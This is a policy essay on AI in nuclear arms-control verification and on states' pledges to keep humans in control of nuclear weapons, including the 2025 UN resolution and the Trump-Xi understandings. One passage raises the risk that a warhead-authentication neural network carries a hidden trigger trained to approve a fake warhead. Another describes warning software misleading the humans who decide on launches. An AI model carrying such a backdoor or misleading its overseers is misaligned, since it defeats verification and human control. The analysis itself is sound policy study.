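The simplest deceptions need no AI. A cheater could put an inflatable missile in an empty silo, or call the loading of extra warheads maintenance. Software adds another weakness, because it can make mistakes that a person would not. In the US Air Force experiment mentioned earlier, a change of viewing angle made a program fail while it still reported success. A country that knew which program its rival used could look for paint patterns or parking arrangements that had the same effect. A treaty could forbid these as deliberate concealment, but the other side could enforce the ban only if it noticed them.

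A government could also forge evidence, by altering a satellite picture to accuse a rival or by feeding false data into a shared monitoring system. Using several satellites with different owners and keeping an unaltered copy of the original data would make this harder. Even honest processing can cause disputes. Two large commercial suppliers now sell images that software has sharpened from a resolution of 30 centimetres to what they say is the equivalent of 15. Some of the detail in such a picture is the software's estimate of what was there. That may be fine for making a map, but detail used to identify a possible warhead should come from the camera.

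Distrust of a rival's software matters more for authenticating warheads than for analyzing satellite images. Under the satellite plan, each country could run its own program on its own images, so neither would have to trust the other's. With a warhead authentication device, both sides must accept its result. The hosts would worry that the device secretly records the weapon's design, while the inspectors would worry that the hosts had trained it to approve a particular fake. Publishing the code would not be enough, because nobody can yet read a neural network's millions of numbers and rule out a hidden trigger.

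The most serious harm would be the loss of facts that both sides accept. Without declarations, each government has only its own estimate of the other's warheads, and the dispute over the "small number" shows that Americans disagree even about what their own estimate means. If people also come to believe that anyone can fake a satellite picture, a government caught cheating can dismiss the evidence as fake and expect some people to believe the denial.

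### Why limits on military AI are harder still

AI may help to verify limits on missiles, but limits on AI itself are harder to verify. Vaynman and Volpe put military AI in the "dead zone", where inspections thorough enough to verify a limit would also reveal too much. Warships have a visible size and shape, and factories take months to convert, whereas a program has no outward appearance and its owner can change its purpose with an update. Inspectors would have to examine how a system works to be sure what it does. But armed forces are adding AI to so many other systems that this could reveal how those work too.

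The trade-off between verification and security could be severe in nuclear command. Suppose two countries agree that no AI may issue a launch order. An inspector would need access to the software, the communications and the procedures for releasing weapons, the same access an attacker would need to disable them. The owner could also install a different version of the software the day after the inspector left. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this is a case where catching cheating requires a great deal of access and a government could safely allow almost none.

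Particular uses of AI are hard to ban because they are hard to tell apart. Software that counts launchers for a treaty can also find them for an attack, so a ban on using it for attacks would probably also block its use in verification.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour instead, since others can observe an action's effects without inspecting the technology behind it. They acknowledge that a violation would then be discovered only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for a rule against, say, harassing satellites, but it is a poor way to enforce a rule about launching nuclear weapons.

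### Can norms do the work of verification?

The history of biological weapons suggests that norms cannot replace verification when cheating is easy to hide. The 1972 convention banned weapons that most countries regarded as abhorrent, but it had no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

Norms have worked better where satellites could check compliance. While Washington and Moscow observed the limits of SALT II, the unratified 1979 treaty, they monitored each other's silos and missile tests from a distance, and neither concealed its forces in ways that would have prevented this. Restraint and monitoring supported each other, so the case does not show that restraint would have lasted without monitoring.

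UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, proposes building on this with "demonstrative verification", in which a state proves its restraint without waiting for a treaty. It might open its silos to commercial satellites and publish the data. This could work well for showing what a country has, but it is much less convincing as evidence that nothing is hidden, because the state chooses what to show and satellite images cannot rule out a secret stockpile. It would prove almost nothing about whether a state was keeping to limits on AI.

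Norms can make states readier to accept checks and make a refusal look bad. There are faint signs of interest. RIA Novosti reported on 19 November 2026 that Trump, asked whether he would propose inspections in the United States, Russia and China, said he thought that would be fine. He added that he would find it hard to give up 2,000 warheads. His remark to reporters did not commit any state to opening its bases, and no agreement followed.

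A more immediate test is whether Washington and Moscow keep leaving each other's surveillance satellites alone. They first promised this in 1972 and repeated it in later treaties, but New START's obligation to do so ended in February 2026. If either side starts hiding its silos or blinding the satellites that photograph them, better software will not help because it will have no images of the silos to analyze.

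## Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons

Inspectors cannot yet confirm how a rival uses AI in nuclear command, so governments have made promises instead. Since 2022, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. If these statements are the start of a norm, governments should expect the same conduct from one another and feel a need to justify any departure from it.

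### From a British strategy to a leaders' meeting

The idea reached official policy through a US commission on AI and national security, which recommended in January 2021 that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the commission also wanted Washington to discuss with Russia and with China how AI affects crisis stability.

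In its defence AI strategy of June 2022, Britain promised "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI, and strongly encouraged other nuclear states to make similar commitments. In August the United States, Britain and France went further in a joint working paper for that year's NPT conference, promising "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Taken literally, the word "informing" extends the promise to warning and advice. The Biden administration repeated the promise in its Nuclear Posture Review that October.

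Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, notes that the original 2023 draft of an American declaration on responsible military AI included this wording, but the current version does not. At a 2024 summit in Seoul on military AI, the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed a document that used it.

Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the American promise, as Thubron reported in *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*. On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a diplomatic success, because China had suspended nuclear talks with the United States earlier that year. But the affirmation covered only the decision itself, not the actions that inform it and carry it out.

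The following month, Congress made it US policy, in Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. The provision covers only the steps after the decision and does not mention the advice that comes before it. A later Congress could also repeal it.

### The UN vote of 2025

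In the autumn of 2025, Mexico proposed the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it, member states demand that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. They urge nuclear-armed states to publish policies that forbid AI in these systems from initiating a decision on nuclear use on its own, and to tell other countries how they carry them out, as far as security allows.

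The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists Argentina and Burundi as the only other opponents when the Assembly's disarmament committee voted in November.

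This looks odd, since the resolution takes note of the British and French promise and of the affirmation by China and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) summarises the explanations. The United States, Britain and France said that the text left out AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia said it was premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. Pakistan thought the resolution was too narrow because it omitted risks beyond command systems, and complained that it did not consider how differently nuclear states run those systems and how much they disclose.

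The three Western governments described the text accurately, since it mentions benefits of AI for verifying disarmament but none for command or early warning. They could still have voted for the principle and recorded a reservation. A wider dislike of international rules on AI may also have influenced the American vote. The United States supported a broader resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, warning of "a global governance regime" for the technology, as Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

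These governments objected to the text, the forum or the timing, and none argued that a machine should be free to decide on nuclear use. If the reasons governments give reveal norms, the vote is better evidence for the principle of human control than the count suggests. It is also evidence that the nuclear powers do not want other countries to define that principle for them.

### The 2026 NPT conference and the Trump-Xi understanding

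Several nuclear powers repeated their promises in national reports for the spring 2026 NPT conference. The Trump administration said it would "in all cases" keep a human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This continuity matters because the same administration had voted against the UN resolution and was speeding up the use of AI in its armed forces. France referred back to the 2022 promise. Russia said that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", and called this approach an "immutable constant".

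According to Kimball, the five NPT nuclear powers removed every passage from the conference's draft that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. The conference then ended without an agreed document, so each of these national pledges remained up to the government that had made it.

In November 2026 Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, where they also joined Putin in a declaration against nuclear war. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He used the administration's term "SI", for super intelligence.

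Bessent's description is broader than the 2024 promise because it covers conventional operations as well as nuclear ones. It is also weaker, because it requires only that a human be "involved", not in control, and does not mention nuclear weapons by name. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work. Even Chinese officers would have to rely on remarks by Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, to know what Xi had promised.

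### Who has promised what

| Who | When | What they promised | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | June 2022 | "human political control" of its nuclear weapons | national AI strategy |
| United States, Britain, France | August 2022 | human control and involvement in actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions | joint working paper |
| United States, China | November 2024 | human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | accounts of a leaders' meeting |
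| US Congress | December 2024 | "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decision | policy statement in a law |
| Pakistan | after December 2024 | support for "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use | written comments to the UN |
| China | November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | government white paper |
| India | February 2026 | nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" | speech at the Conference on Disarmament |
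| United States | May 2026 | a human "in the loop" for informing and executing decisions | national report to the NPT conference |
| Russia | May 2026 | human judgement has "a decisive role" | national report to the NPT conference |
| United States, China | November 2026 | AI not "autonomous for major military actions" | Bessent's television interview |

Israel and North Korea have not pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Israel does not acknowledge having any, so it could hardly promise to control them in a particular way. North Korea's silence is more worrying because its 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law may mean only that officers would follow a plan prepared in advance, but its wording seems at odds with the pledge other states have made.

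Perry World House wrote in November 2026 that governments find it easy to disavow an AI that launches nuclear weapons by itself but "have not yet made formal commitments" to renounce one. This can be reconciled with the table if a formal commitment means an obligation to another state. The working paper, the white paper and the national reports state a government's own policy, which it can change without breaking an agreement. The 2024 affirmation involved two governments but created no legal duty, and the American law creates no obligation to another country. The Arms Control Association uses the term in the same way when it calls for "a formal commitment by the major nuclear-armed states".

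Human control could be a norm without a treaty, since no treaty among the nuclear powers backs the norm of non-use either. Britain, the United States and Pakistan have each urged other nuclear states to make the same promise, in addition to stating their own policy. Countries without nuclear weapons have joined the call. 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that on 4 December the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control.

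But governments have given up little to keep the promise so far. Few leaders would want to give a machine their most important power, though one might want an automated launch system to make a threat more believable. No one has had to keep the promise when breaking it offered a large advantage. If a leader who wanted such a system decided against it and cited the promise as the reason, that would be much stronger evidence that the promise restrains governments than another statement would be.

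### What human control leaves out

Suppose that during a crisis, software detects what looks like a missile launch, rates it as a probable attack and offers the president three responses. With a few minutes left, the president chooses one and officers carry out the order. The United States could truthfully say it had kept the 2024 promise, because a person made the decision. But both the president's belief that an attack was probable and the options he or she considered would have come from the software.

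The three-country wording of 2022 should cover more of this chain because it includes informing the decision, but it is unclear how much a person would have to do. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human "in the loop" concerns weapons that need an operator to select and authorise each target. It does not cover what a person should do with a warning assessment that software has assembled from thousands of signals. An officer who reads the assessment and passes it on is involved, but may have no way to check it.

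Armed forces can therefore add AI to warning and analysis without breaking their pledge to keep humans in control. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret large streams of data. Kimball cites Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed the Pentagon's joint AI centre, as warning that using AI to combine data from many sources may give leaders false confidence in what they see. MP-IDSA likewise doubts that human oversight of a launch is adequate if people must decide under intense stress with AI's help.

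A promise to keep humans in control of the final decision does not restrict the use of software to choose targets. Software could choose targets for a war plan years before a crisis, and a president might later approve the plan without knowing how it was made. Software could also revise the plan during a war, as some targets disappear and others become more important.

The pledges also do not cover non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command, such as cyberattacks. An autonomous cyber weapon might damage a rival's warning network without anyone having ordered a nuclear operation. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes proposals by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems, and Jiang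 wants an explicit ban on autonomous attacks against those systems. They are concerned that the victim might have only minutes to work out whether a malfunction or a government was responsible. A rule for machines alone would leave much of the danger in place, because most teams with a cyber weapon in Schneider and colleagues' wargame were willing to attack nuclear command.

### Russia's objections and China's promise of no first use

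Russia accepts human control as "an important constraint" on weapons that use AI, and says a human decision-maker bears responsibility for the use of force. It does not want international agreements to include terms such as "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human control and judgement", because international law does not clearly define them.

SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) supports Moscow's point about the language, finding little clarity about national positions or what the main terms mean. Jiang draws the opposite conclusion from Moscow and wants Washington and Beijing to agree on a definition of meaningful human control, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy.

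Russia's objection would be easier to accept if Russia were helping to write a better definition. It says the nuclear powers should discuss the subject before the General Assembly does, but Kimball reports that those powers have held no sustained discussions on how each would put the principle into practice. Russia's own wording also leaves it much freedom. A semi-automated launch system like the Soviet Perimetr might fit a promise that human judgement plays "a decisive role", since a person has to activate it. It would be much harder to reconcile with the American promise to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" when executing a decision.

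Another objection to the human control pledges is that they govern who decides to use nuclear weapons but don't limit what that person may decide. A president who personally ordered a nuclear attack on a country that had used none would satisfy every human control pledge in the table. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, which would rule out such an attack, and in 2024 it proposed that the five NPT nuclear powers negotiate a treaty on no first use.

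The two promises would work well together. A government that will not fire first, and is prepared to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating, has less need for software that turns a warning into a launch recommendation within minutes. Kimball proposes a similar combination, in which nuclear states would add to their promise on AI by moving away from prompt retaliation and agreeing that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack.

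Tying a pledge of human control over nuclear weapons to a pledge of no first use would probably block both. The United States has refused to rule out using nuclear weapons first, partly to reassure its allies, and many American officials doubt that China would keep its own no-first-use pledge in a war. In November 2024, China accepted human control without an American pledge of no first use. Negotiators can therefore pursue human control separately, although China has reason to regard it as a smaller restraint than no first use.

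### From a promise to working safeguards

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states need agreements to turn a broad political principle into operational safeguards. The measures under discussion range from steps a government could take alone to rules that would need a rival's consent.

Fail-safe reviews are the easiest to begin because no country would have to admit foreign inspectors or wait for a rival to go first. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026), Isabelle Williams recommends that each country periodically examine its nuclear weapons and their component systems for risks from AI. A review team could feed false data into a warning program, as happened by accident at NORAD in 1979, to see whether officers noticed. But a rival would learn only that a review had taken place, unless the government published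 some of the findings.

Such a review could also check for what Kimball calls "firebreaks", barriers that stop a system from taking a nuclear action without human approval. He would keep AI used for early warning physically disconnected from the equipment that authorises a launch. Physical separation is a better safeguard than software because an update cannot remove it. It would prevent a program from launching missiles by itself, but the program could still mislead the person deciding whether to launch. Kimball would therefore also forbid AI-assisted software from selecting nuclear targets, though armed forces would give up more under that ban.

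An exchange of definitions would reveal less about secret systems than an inspection. Each government could say whether a human must see the original sensor data, must be able to reject the software's assessment, or need only approve the final order. Even differing answers would be useful, because Washington would know that Beijing meant something else by the same phrase. Kimball wants nuclear states to go further and regularly tell a standing group of experts what AI they use in nuclear command and how they limit the risks. No nuclear-armed state voted for the General Assembly's milder request to inform other states voluntarily, so regular reporting is unlikely soon.

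The United States and China have made the most progress on incident channels. At their Washington summit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold an AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Xinhua's list does not specify whether the AI channel would cover nuclear command. Jiang had proposed a dedicated military hotline on which either side could explain that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

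A communication channel works only if the other side answers and believes what it hears. In February 2023, China declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. An attacker could also use the channel to claim that a deliberate cyberattack was a malfunction. Regular exchanges about minor incidents would help officials judge an explanation given in a crisis, because they could compare it with earlier ones.

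Testing standards could set how reliable a system must be before anyone uses it near nuclear decisions. Proving a very low error rate takes many trials. If a program makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it raises fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 cases would therefore take about 30,000 trials without a false alarm, and trials cannot fully reproduce a real crisis. A standard could still require tests with misleading data and repeated questions, which would expose the inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found in language models.

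### The easiest way in, or a substitute for limits?

Perry World House makes the best case for starting with AI, which governments are already discussing while treaty talks have stalled. China may also prefer to discuss AI, where it is one of the two leading countries, rather than warhead numbers, where it is the smaller power under pressure to accept limits. Events in 2024 support this, since Beijing stopped discussing nuclear arms control and then agreed to a pledge on nuclear weapons and AI.

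A common objection to such agreements is that the technology changes too quickly. Perry World House replies that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement made now would shape systems that will be changing for years. It adds that AI's commercial origins help, because companies' standards and testing practices are already partly public. Negotiators could refer to them without revealing classified programmes. This makes a shared vocabulary for testing more plausible, though commercial tests would need to be adapted heavily for missile warning. States may also prefer to keep their options open while they learn what AI can do for them.

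Another advantage for negotiators is that the pledge requires no one to give up a weapon, so leaders can accept it even when they distrust each other. Officials who meet to discuss it may get used to discussing harder questions. The talks would also bring together AI experts and people who run nuclear forces, who might otherwise seldom meet a rival's experts.

The pledge is easy to make, which is also the main argument against relying on it. A government that trusted a promise it could not check might neglect to protect itself against a rival's automated system or mistakes in its own warning software. The public might also take "human control" to mean that AI has no influence on nuclear decisions. Either misunderstanding would leave people less safe than openly admitting how little the promise covers. The pledge is still worth keeping if it is described accurately, because a government would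 find it embarrassing to announce an automated launch system after promising human control.

It is harder to judge whether the pledge replaces real limits. New START began to decline long before these statements, and for other reasons, so there is no good evidence that they displaced a treaty. But leaders do have an incentive to substitute pledges for limits, because a pledge lets them claim a success on nuclear danger without giving up any warheads. Bessent counted the understanding on military AI among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, which produced no limit on any country's nuclear weapons.
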